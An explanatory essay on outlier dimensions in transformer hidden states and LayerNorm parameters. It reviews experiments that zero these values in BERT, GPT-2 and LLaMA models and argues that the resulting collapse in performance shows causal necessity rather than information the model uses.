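# What zeroing an outlier dimension shows: causal necessity versus representational content

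## Outlier dimensions, normalization and what it means to remove one

A transformer is the neural network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises those lists through a stack of layers before it makes a prediction. In many trained transformers, a few positions in these lists, called outlier dimensions, hold numbers far larger than the rest. Outlier dimensions make it harder to run models at lower numerical precision, and researchers have found that setting these few numbers to zero can ruin a model's predictions. Whether this damage shows that the numbers carry important information about the text depends on how the network processes its internal values and on exactly what the experimenter set to zero.

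### Hidden states and the residual stream

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a transformer computes for one token by the end of a given layer. Each position in the vector is called a dimension, or coordinate, and has the same index for every token. In BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words, each hidden state has 768 dimensions.

Layers add to the hidden state and do not overwrite it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the step as

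$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ covers the two working parts of a layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream: the token's original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes by adding its own result back in. Whatever a layer has written stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

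Nothing in this arrangement gives a single coordinate a special role, because a linear map mixes all of them. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight matrix to match, and get a model that computes the same function, apart from a small dependence on the coordinates in some normalization layers. So a strong signal should spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, instead found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model reached magnitudes above 6. They then trained a version in which every read and every write passed through its own random rotation. It performed practically as well as the original, and the extreme values on single coordinates of the stream disappeared. They provisionally attribute these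 values to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its weight updates coordinate by coordinate. Large values are therefore probably concentrated on single coordinates as a by-product of training, and a model can do without this concentration. The experiment leaves open whether the signal itself matters, since a rotation spreads a large signal over many coordinates without making it smaller.

Experimenters usually measure damage to a model with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all positions. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Each additional unit of loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, so when a model breaks, its perplexity rises far more than its loss. LLaMA2-7B, Meta's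 seven-billion-parameter model, has a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text, which corresponds to a loss of about 1.70.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the size of hidden states under control. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version known as LayerNorm. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ coordinates it computes a mean and a variance across the coordinates,

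$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(h_j-\mu)^2,$$

and then returns, for each coordinate $i$,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i .$$

Each coordinate $i$ has a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and bias $\beta_i$, which are the same for every token. The mean and variance are computed separately for each token and shared by all its coordinates. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

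Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper variant that skips the subtraction of the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}h_j^2}.$$

When the coordinates average to zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only in the learned bias. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists the bias as the second difference between them, since RMSNorm usually has a scale $\gamma$ but no bias $\beta$.

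Multiplying every coordinate of $h$ by the same positive number leaves the output of both operations unchanged (up to the effect of $\epsilon$), so the next component receives only the proportions among the coordinates. Because the divisor depends on all the coordinates, changing one very large coordinate also changes the normalized value of every other.

Transformers differ in where they put this step. In the original design, now known as post-norm, normalization comes after the addition; in pre-norm it applies only to the copy that the layer reads:

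$$\text{post-norm: } h_\ell = \mathrm{LN}\big(h_{\ell-1}+f(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+f\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

Here LN stands for either kind of normalization and $f$ for attention or the feed-forward network, so a full layer performs the step twice. A pre-norm model also normalizes just before it predicts. BERT is post-norm. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's Llama models are pre-norm, and the Llama models use RMSNorm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed why the field moved to pre-norm in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. At the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients near the output and needs a learning-rate warm-up, while their pre-norm models trained well without one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard.

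In a post-norm model, every layer's output has just passed through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so an extreme $\beta_i$ adds the same offset to coordinate $i$ at every token, whatever the text. A pre-norm model never rescales the stream itself, so a large value written to it can persist through the rest of the network (*Peri-LN*, 2025). Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the largest values appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost unchanged until layer 30.

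### What researchers have called an outlier

The literature uses the word for at least three different things, each with its own detection rule.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, used the model's parameters to identify outlier dimensions. For the LayerNorm at the end of each BERT layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 768 scales and of the 768 biases. A dimension counted as an outlier if its scale and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from their respective means in at least half of the layers. They required only a third of the layers for BERT-large, and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. In BERT-base the rule picks out dimensions 308 and 381.

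The paper describes these parameters as high-magnitude, but "extreme" fits its own figures better. The scale of dimension 381 is below average in all twelve layers and is the smallest of all 768 in six of them. In layer 11 its scale is 0.185, against an average of 0.817, while its bias is 1.234, the largest in the layer. Dimension 308 has an unusually small scale in the early layers and the largest scale of any dimension in layers 8 to 11. Even so, on Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had hidden states with abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier positions.

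In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied activations, the values a model computes while it runs. They wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers, and a single huge value reduces the precision of every value that shares its scaling factor. A dimension counts as an outlier feature under their rule if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose the magnitude threshold because using higher precision for every dimension that reached 6 was enough to stop the loss of quality. They set the other two limits so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier.

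In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values across the network. They all occur in just six dimensions and affect about 75% of token positions. *llm int8 and emergent features* (Dettmers, 2022), a blog post about the work, gives −60, −45, −51 and −35 as sample values for such a dimension, while an ordinary dimension holds values like −0.10 or 0.08. Nearly all outlier features are either always positive or always negative.

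Sun and colleagues describe a third object, the massive activation. This is a single value at one token and one dimension, with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That model has at most four massive activations, because they occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has two, both at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

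Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations are just the peaks of outlier features. They applied the rule of Dettmers and colleagues to the two LLaMA2 models, and also required a dimension to pass it on more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which was a dimension with massive activations. The definitions allow overlap, since dimension 1415 could also have exceeded 6 at many ordinary tokens, but it evidently does not do so often enough to qualify. The check shows that the two phenomena can occur in different dimensions, but it covers only two models of one family, and other models may still have dimensions that meet both descriptions.

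### What researchers have done to remove one

All three groups set something to zero and reported far more damage than from zeroing randomly chosen or ordinary values, but their operations have little in common.

Kovaleva and colleagues edited the model by setting $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ to zero in the final LayerNorm of every layer, which makes coordinate $i$ of each layer's output zero for every token. Removing both outlier dimensions of BERT-base this way means zeroing 48 parameters (two dimensions, twelve layers, a scale and a bias each). On a passage of 256 tokens, this sets 6,144 hidden-state values to zero.

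Their experiment on GPT-2 had to be different because a pre-norm layer does not end in a normalization. They zeroed the weights and biases through which each feed-forward network writes to the chosen coordinate. This removes the feed-forward networks' contribution but leaves whatever the embedding and the attention layers have written there, so it is a weaker intervention than the one on BERT, although both are called disabling a dimension.

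Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outlier coordinates in the hidden states at all tokens, without changing the parameters. To study attention, they zeroed the coordinates just before one layer's attention projections, recorded the change in the attention probabilities, and passed the unaltered values on so that errors could not accumulate across layers. To measure perplexity, they passed the altered hidden states through the rest of the model. With six dimensions and 2,048 tokens, this sets 12,288 numbers to zero in a single layer.

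Sun and colleagues ran the model up to the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), set those activations to zero, and let the computation continue as normal. They changed at most four numbers, and only at that layer. They left the same dimensions unchanged at every other token, and later layers could still write to them.

| Work | What counts as an outlier | What the experimenters set to zero | Extent |
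|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | A dimension with extreme LayerNorm scale and bias in at least half of the layers | The scale and bias of that dimension | Every layer, every token |
| Dettmers and colleagues | A dimension with magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions | The coordinate in the hidden state | Every token; one layer at a time for attention, carried through the model for perplexity |
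| Sun and colleagues | A single value above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | Up to four single values | One layer, one or two tokens |

A finding about one of these operations therefore does not transfer to the others without further argument. If four numbers in LLaMA2-7B are nearly the same for every text, we can infer little from that about six dimensions that are large at three quarters of all tokens. The interventions also act at different points in the network. After the edit to BERT, the next attention layer receives a vector with one coordinate set to zero and the others unchanged. In LLaMA2, the altered state goes straight into a normalization layer, which now divides it by a much smaller number.

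Yet all of these experiments raise the same problem of interpretation. Replacing a very large value with zero makes the model stop working, but this could happen for two reasons. The value may have carried information about the text that later layers needed. Or it may have carried no such information, and the later layers failed because they received a vector unlike any they had received in training. A further experiment is needed to distinguish these explanations.

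## The collapse after zeroing and the argument built on it

Kovaleva and colleagues ran their experiments on ten models released between 2018 and 2020: six from the BERT family, plus ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2. All are small by today's standards, and all except GPT-2 are post-norm, while most current models are pre-norm, so the exact figures do not carry over. But researchers still draw conclusions about information from such figures, and these experiments are a good place to examine that reasoning because they are so well documented.

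### Loss on masked words

Kovaleva and colleagues measured language modelling on passages of up to 256 tokens from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They hid 15% of the tokens and computed the loss on the hidden ones. They then computed the loss again with a dimension's scale and bias zeroed in every layer, both for each dimension in turn and for all of a model's outlier dimensions together. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen ordinary dimensions and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

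| Model | Full model | Worst single outlier zeroed | All outliers zeroed | Equally many random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

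In BERT-base, the edit changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters and raises perplexity from about 10 to about 93. In RoBERTa, perplexity rises from about 7 to about 2,600. Kovaleva and colleagues write that 24 parameters are enough to raise RoBERTa's loss almost fourfold, but in their table 24 parameters raise it 2.6-fold, and the almost fourfold rise takes 48. Zeroing random dimensions never changes the loss by more than 0.04.

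The damage is also visible in RoBERTa's output. Given a paragraph about the film *Ghostbusters* with six words hidden, the intact model filled every gap with a correct or plausible word, and it still did so with two random dimensions zeroed. With its two outlier dimensions zeroed instead, it produced the phrase "acker of comedy, dinner, and horror". The original had "deft blend" in place of "acker", and those words were not hidden, so zeroing the outlier dimensions also impaired the model's handling of the visible text.

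Zeroing two outlier dimensions together does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In BERT-base, zeroing dimension 308 alone adds about 1.0 to the loss and zeroing dimension 381 alone adds about 0.1, but zeroing both adds 2.2. We would expect this if the two dimensions held some of the same information, so that each could compensate for the loss of the other. We would also expect it if later layers could handle slightly unusual inputs but failed on very unusual ones.

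### Fine-tuned tasks and the replication

Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on one specific task. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding, then zeroed the outlier dimensions. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, accuracy fell by 27.9 points from 84.1. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, the score fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions changed no score by more than 1.1 points.

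Which dimension matters more depends on the task. Zeroing dimension 308 lowers the score by 23.4 points on STS-B but only 2.2 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Zeroing dimension 381 lowers the score by 4.4 points on STS-B and 22.2 on CoLA.

These results come from a single initialization, and scores on small GLUE tasks are known to vary between runs. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs per task in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022). The table gives means and standard deviations for five of their eight tasks. SST-2 involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and MRPC involves judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

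| Task | Full model | Two random dimensions zeroed | 308 zeroed | 381 zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 1.1 | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 58.4 ± 3.3 |
| STS-B | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 17.4 | 78.1 ± 4.8 | 35.7 ± 15.3 |
| CoLA | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 56.4 ± 1.5 | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 9.4 | 15.9 ± 4.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 76.0 ± 2.4 |
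| MRPC | 84.3 ± 1.1 | 84.3 ± 0.9 | 54.0 ± 12.3 | 64.6 ± 15.2 | 55.1 ± 16.3 |

The collapse is clearly real. The 26-point drop on MNLI is many times the variation between runs and close to the original drop of 27.9 points. The size of the drop on STS-B and MRPC is much less certain, since two runs of the same experiment can differ by 15 points or more. Puccetti and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa, where MNLI accuracy falls from 87.6 to 59.4 without dimension 588 and to 44.9 without both 588 and 77. They attribute the collapse to a link between outlier dimensions and token frequency in the training data.

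Puccetti and colleagues also changed the definition of "outlier dimension". Some dimensions meet the criteria of magnitude and position, but zeroing them does not harm the model, so the new definition also requires that zeroing a dimension do at least five times more damage to accuracy on MNLI. This is practical for studying the collapse, but it makes the harm from zeroing outlier dimensions true by definition and excludes large dimensions that the model does not need.

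### Other architectures

Zeroing two dimensions raised ELECTRA's loss from 4.8 to 8.1 and XLNet's from 5.2 to 8.4. BART's loss, which Kovaleva and colleagues measured on summarizing news articles, rose from 3.1 to 4.4.

Disabling the most harmful dimension in the 770-million-parameter version of GPT-2 raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to losing individual weights. It is at least as plausible that the effect was small because their intervention on GPT-2 was weaker. They zeroed about 185,000 feed-forward weights, but the embedding and attention layers may still have supplied much of the dimension's value. Disabling six dimensions at once raised perplexity more than 300-fold, which corresponds to a rise of at least 5.7 in loss.

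Puccetti and colleagues also tested models that don't process text. Zeroing two outlier dimensions in a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, lowered its score from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 classes and from 98.6% to 98.5% on a task with ten. They found no outliers in a protein sequence model or an audio model.

### Magnitude and position

Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether zeroing any large parameters in BERT-base would raise the loss as much as zeroing the two outlier dimensions. They sorted all the final-LayerNorm scales in the model by magnitude and zeroed the top 24, each with its bias. They then did the same with the 24 largest biases and their scales. Each edit changes 48 parameters, as many as zeroing the outlier dimensions does, but the parameters can belong to different dimensions in different layers. The loss rose to 2.74 for the largest scales and 3.42 for the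 largest biases, compared with 4.53 for the outlier dimensions. They conclude that the effect depends on both magnitude and position, meaning that extreme parameters recur in the same dimension from layer to layer. In a blog post, they add that earlier work on pruning (removing weights to shrink a model) missed the effect because nobody had removed the same position throughout the network.

These controls probably overlap with the outlier dimensions. Dimension 308 has the largest scale in four layers, and one of the two outlier dimensions has the largest bias in eight of the twelve layers, so a list of the most extreme parameters in the whole model likely includes several from these two dimensions. The pattern of losses is consistent with this overlap. The 12 most extreme pairs already bring the loss to 2.72 (scales) and 3.21 (biases), and the next 12 add only 0.02 and 0.21.

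In a further test, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the two outlier dimensions in some layers only.

| Layers edited | None | 1 | 12 | 11–12 | 9–12 | 7–12 | 1–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 4.53 |

BERT's architecture partly explains this. The edit changes only the second of the two LayerNorms in each layer. The first, which follows attention, keeps its own scale and bias, which are also extreme at dimensions 308 and 381, so it adds an offset back to the edited coordinate half a layer later. Editing one layer therefore interrupts the offset only briefly, while editing all twelve interrupts it in every layer.

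The effect in layer 12 is small, probably because zeroing changes little there. The two dimensions have biases of only 0.225 and −0.021 in that layer, and their scales are below average. In layer 1, dimension 308 has a bias of −1.325, farther from zero than in any other layer, yet removing it barely affects the model. A large change to a hidden state is thus not enough to ruin the model. The effect also depends on where the change happens and whether later layers repair it. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed each dimension in one layer at a time and found that removing 381 does the most damage in layers 4 to 6, and removing 308 in layers 10 and 11.

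### From collapse to content

Kovaleva and colleagues mostly make claims about performance, and they say openly that they do not know why outlier dimensions arise. But they introduce one of their experiments as a test of whether fine-tuning lets a model "recover the information from rest of the parameters", which assumes that the zeroed dimensions held information. Written out, the argument behind that assumption runs:

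1. Zeroing a dimension removes what the dimension carries.
2. The model then performs much worse.
3. Zeroing random dimensions does not have this effect.
4. Therefore the dimension carries important information about the text.

Premise 1 is true, but the damage from zeroing could come from losing either of two terms. The final LayerNorm outputs $\gamma_i\,\hat{x}_i + \beta_i$ at coordinate $i$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the normalized value. The first term varies with the text and can carry information about it, while the second is constant. Zeroing $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ removes both terms.

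Zeroing may remove mostly a constant from one of BERT-base's two outlier dimensions and much more variation from the other. In layer 11, dimension 381 has a scale of 0.185 and a bias of 1.234. If $\hat{x}_i$ lies between −1 and 1, the coordinate stays between 1.05 and 1.42, so most of what zeroing removes is a constant. Dimension 308 in the same layer has a scale of 1.671 and a bias of −0.667, so the same range of $\hat{x}_i$ takes it from −2.34 to 1.00. This coordinate could easily be zero on real text, and zeroing it removes a good deal of variation. The true $\hat{x}_i$ may lie outside this range, so only measurements on text can show how much each coordinate varies. Kovaleva and colleagues always zeroed the scale and bias together. Zeroing the scale alone would have removed the variation and kept the offset.

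They mention preliminary runs, without giving figures, in which they zeroed the outlier positions in the input embeddings and the linear layers and saw no significant change in performance. The embeddings are one source of the token-dependent part of the coordinate, so this is weak evidence that the offset causes the damage.

Premise 2 is secure after the replication, but only for a model whose other weights stay fixed and only for replacement by zero, since nobody in these experiments tried another value. The collapse is also partial. On MNLI, BERT-base without its outliers still scores about 56%, while guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

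Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Zeroing coordinate $i$ moves the hidden state by a distance of exactly $|h_i|$. A random coordinate is usually small, so the control compares a large disturbance with a small one. In the sample values Dettmers gave for a larger model, an outlier coordinate of −60 is 600 times as large in magnitude as an ordinary one of 0.1. Because distances combine as the root of a sum of squares, moving the hidden state equally far would require zeroing 360,000 such ordinary coordinates, and no model in these experiments has nearly that many. The gap in BERT is much narrower, but the layer-11 bias of dimension 381 is still about 16 times the typical bias in that layer. Averaging over 1,000 random draws gives a precise estimate of the effect of a small disturbance, but doesn't correct for the difference in size.

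An ordinary coordinate also tends to take values on both sides of zero, so replacing it with zero gives later layers a value that was common in training. Zero may not be a common value for an outlier dimension. A fair control would change the hidden state by as much as zeroing the outlier does, but leave the outlier dimension unchanged.

A simple example shows that the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises hold. Suppose one coordinate equals 50 for every token of every text, so it carries no information about the text. The later weights were trained with that 50 always present, and their outputs depend on it. Zeroing the coordinate could wreck the model, while zeroing random coordinates would not.

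### Recovery after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the outlier dimensions before fine-tuning instead of after, so that the other weights could adapt, and the damage almost disappeared.

| Task | Full model | Change when zeroing follows fine-tuning | Change when zeroing precedes fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.1 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
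| SST-2 | 92.5 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.6 | −12.2 | −2.3 |

More than any of their other results, this one weakens the inference that the two dimensions store content because zeroing them causes a collapse. If they had been the only place where BERT kept something that MNLI requires, the model would have had to relearn it from scratch in four passes through the training data. More plausibly, the other weights only needed to adjust to an input without the usual large values.

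A small loss in performance remains. Kovaleva and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1 points, although the nine figures in their table average 1.5. In the replication by Puccetti and colleagues, the intact model's MNLI scores varied by only 0.2 between runs, so a drop of 1.4 is probably more than noise. Puccetti and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the recovery when they write that it occurs "without any negative effects".

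Kovaleva and colleagues do not state whether they held the zeroed parameters at zero during fine-tuning. Even if they did not, the recovery on STS-B, at least, must have come from the other weights, because training was too short to restore the zeroed ones. STS-B has at most 8,600 examples, which at their batch size of 64 means about 540 training steps in total. With an Adam-type optimizer, the usual choice for BERT, each step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, here 0.00005. Over the whole run, a bias could therefore return to only about 0.03, while the original values went as high as 1.3.

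Kovaleva and colleagues expected the model to recover, but cautioned that even a BERT fine-tuned from random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well. A good score after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that the lost information was also stored elsewhere in the pre-trained model, because the model may have learned the task from scratch.

They base this on an earlier paper by three of them, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), whose figures support the caveat only for some tasks. BERT fine-tuned from random weights scored 80.5 on SST-2 and 61.0 on MNLI, compared with 92 and 78.6 from pre-trained weights. On STS-B, it scored 2.9, compared with 82.7 from pre-trained weights. A BERT that loses its outlier dimensions before fine-tuning scores about 87 on STS-B, so it must be using what pre-training left in the remaining weights.

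So the pre-trained model had most of what these tasks need outside the two dimensions, or could easily reconstruct it. The dimensions may still have held a copy of information that was available elsewhere, or information that GLUE does not test. One could check the second possibility by continuing pre-training with the dimensions at zero and seeing whether the loss on masked words returns to 2.30, but Kovaleva and colleagues did not report such a run.

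The dependence on outlier dimensions also develops over time. Puccetti and colleagues fine-tuned saved checkpoints of another BERT-base on MNLI, then zeroed each one's outliers. The damage appears only after about 80,000 steps of pre-training and grows until about a million. This pattern would appear if later weights gradually adjusted to a large value that is always present, but also if the dimension gradually took on more content. Kovaleva and colleagues had seen extreme parameters emerge in a smaller BERT at around 50,000 steps, just as its loss began to fall. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the learning-rate warm-up ended at the same time, so the coincidence is poor evidence that the outliers caused the improvement.

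### A recent use of the same inference

Researchers still use ablation to argue that part of a model is important. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) studied the attention weights of eleven models, including LLaMA-3-8B. Attention uses four weight matrices in each layer. The query and key matrices determine which tokens draw on which others, the value matrix determines what they receive, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each with a strength called a singular value. Random matrix theory predicts how strong the components of a random matrix can be, and Dewage and colleagues treat every singular value above that limit as an outlier.

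These outliers are in the weights, so they differ from outlier dimensions in the hidden state, though the two sometimes overlap. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, the query matrices of all 32 layers have unusually large weights on dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions with massive activations. But Dewage and colleagues did not ablate single dimensions.

They replaced the outliers with zero in every experiment. In Mistral-7B, they zeroed all 112,458 outlying singular values. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.627 to 0.269, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Accuracy on two other tests also fell to chance level. They call this causal evidence that the outliers "encode a dominant learned component". In LLaMA-3-8B, they zeroed individual weights larger than four standard deviations. This lowered MMLU accuracy by 21.8 points in the key matrices, 17.2 in the query matrices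 and 4.8 in the value matrices, and they infer that the key matrices matter most per weight removed.

As in the BERT experiments, the control components were weaker than the outliers. Dewage and colleagues chose them at random from the components below the limit, taking as many as there were outliers or somewhat fewer. In Mistral-7B the outliers make up 75% to 88% of the total squared strength of the query, key and output matrices, so zeroing them deletes most of each matrix. Dewage and colleagues ran the control on all four matrices only in LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, so there is no direct comparison within Mistral-7B.

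In one of the controls, Dewage and colleagues zeroed 7,013 weak components in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, and accuracy on MMLU also collapsed, from 0.660 to 0.254. By the reasoning they applied to the outliers, these components must also encode something important, although the method had grouped them with the noise. They accept that the weak components contain learned structure, and they describe the random removals as diagnostic contrasts that still need repeating with more random draws.

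## Necessary, informative, used: three properties that come apart

A model can fail without a value even when that value holds no information, as the example of the coordinate fixed at 50 showed. A model can also carry information that it never uses.

### Definitions

Take a model with trained weights $\theta$, and let $h_j(x)$ be coordinate $j$ of the hidden state at a given layer and token when the model runs on input $x$. The necessity of this coordinate is the expected rise in loss when an experimenter replaces its value with a number $v$ and lets the later layers run on the result:

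$$N_j(v;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_\theta(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_j = v))\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_\theta(x)\big].$$

The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a value that someone sets from outside. Because $N_j$ is a function of both $v$ and $\theta$, a coordinate is necessary or unnecessary only relative to a choice of both. Zeroing measures only $N_j(0;\theta)$.

A coordinate is informative about a property $Z$ of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, if knowing the coordinate reduces uncertainty about $Z$. Mutual information measures the reduction,

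$$I(Z;h_j) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h_j),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes to test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict $Z$ from the model's internal values. The probe's loss is an upper bound on $H(Z \mid h_j)$, so a successful probe proves that the information is there. An unsuccessful one proves little, since a different probe might have found it.

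A claim that a coordinate is informative has to name the property it is informative about. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several disciplines use the word "representation". In the loosest sense it describes, any non-constant function of some data represents that data, so every coordinate that varies with the text represents the text.

A model uses a coordinate if later computation responds to changes in it in a way that matters for the output. Harding tests this by removing the information about $Z$ from the hidden state, leaving the information about other properties intact, and checking whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about number moves both to 50%, the model was using it. If the model instead switches to "was"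 and "were" and still gives the singular a higher probability, its score may drop just as far, but that isn't evidence that it used number. Harding suggests that an unexpected kind of damage means the intervention disturbed something else.

By this standard, RoBERTa's collapse is poor evidence of use, because its errors did not relate to any one property. The two dimensions may still have held something that every prediction requires.

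Here, a coordinate has content about $Z$ if it carries information about $Z$ and the model uses that information. Using the coordinate for something else doesn't count. For example, a coordinate that tracks sentence length will also correlate with grammatical complexity, but a model that uses only the length is not using the information about grammar. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly argues that high mutual information does not make a state a representation unless later operations are sensitive to what the state is about.

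Use depends on which output is measured, so content does too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticizes Harding's criteria for this, because a claim that holds for only one task explains less. But the damage from zeroing dimension 308 of BERT-base depends on the task, so a single description of what the dimension does would hide that difference.

### A constant plus a variation

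Any coordinate can be split into its average and the part that changes with the input:

$$h_j(x) = m_j + d_j(x), \qquad m_j = \mathbb{E}_x[h_j(x)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_x[d_j(x)] = 0.$$

Adding the constant $m_j$ to the variation $d_j$ does not change what one can predict from it, so $I(Z;h_j) = I(Z;d_j)$. If $d_j$ is zero for every input, then knowing $h_j$ does not reduce uncertainty about $Z$. In that case $H(Z \mid h_j) = H(Z)$, and the mutual information is zero for every property $Z$. This holds however large $m_j$ is and however much the network depends on it.

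A small example shows how necessity mixes the two parts. Suppose the model's output is $w\,h_j + c$, the output matches the target exactly, and the loss is the squared error. Setting $h_j$ to $v$ then produces an error of $w(v - m_j - d_j)$, and the expected rise in loss is

$$N_j(v) = w^2\big[(v-m_j)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d_j)\big].$$

The first term measures how far the replacement is from the usual value, and the second measures how much the coordinate varies. For the coordinate fixed at 50, replacing it with zero raises the loss by $2{,}500\,w^2$, and replacing it with 50 leaves the loss unchanged. In a real transformer the loss does not separate neatly into these two terms, because the later layers are not linear, but a single measurement at $v=0$ still gives only the combined effect.

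A coordinate that is nearly constant, unlike one that is exactly constant, can still carry information. For example, a coordinate that equals 1,000 when the subject is singular and 1,001 when it is plural varies by only a tenth of a percent. If both cases are equally common, it carries one bit, which is all the information there is about the subject's number. The size of the variation alone does not determine whether later layers can respond to the difference and so use that information.

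The bias of a linear layer is a clear example of something that is necessary but carries no information about the input. The formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, $F = 1.8\,C + 32$, has the same form as a layer $y = Wx + b$. Replacing 32 with 0 makes every answer wrong by 32 degrees, but the 32 is the same for every temperature, so nobody could learn anything about today's temperature from it. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to the bias $b$ because the activations' values hardly depend on the text.

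### Information held in two places

A coordinate can also carry content without being necessary. Suppose two coordinates each equal 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a later layer outputs "true" when their sum is at least 1. Zeroing one coordinate doesn't change the output, but zeroing both makes it always "false". Setting one coordinate to 1 would make the layer output "true" for every false statement, so whether the coordinate counts as necessary depends on the replacement value $v$. If the layer instead took a majority vote over three copies, replacing a single copy with any value would never change the output.

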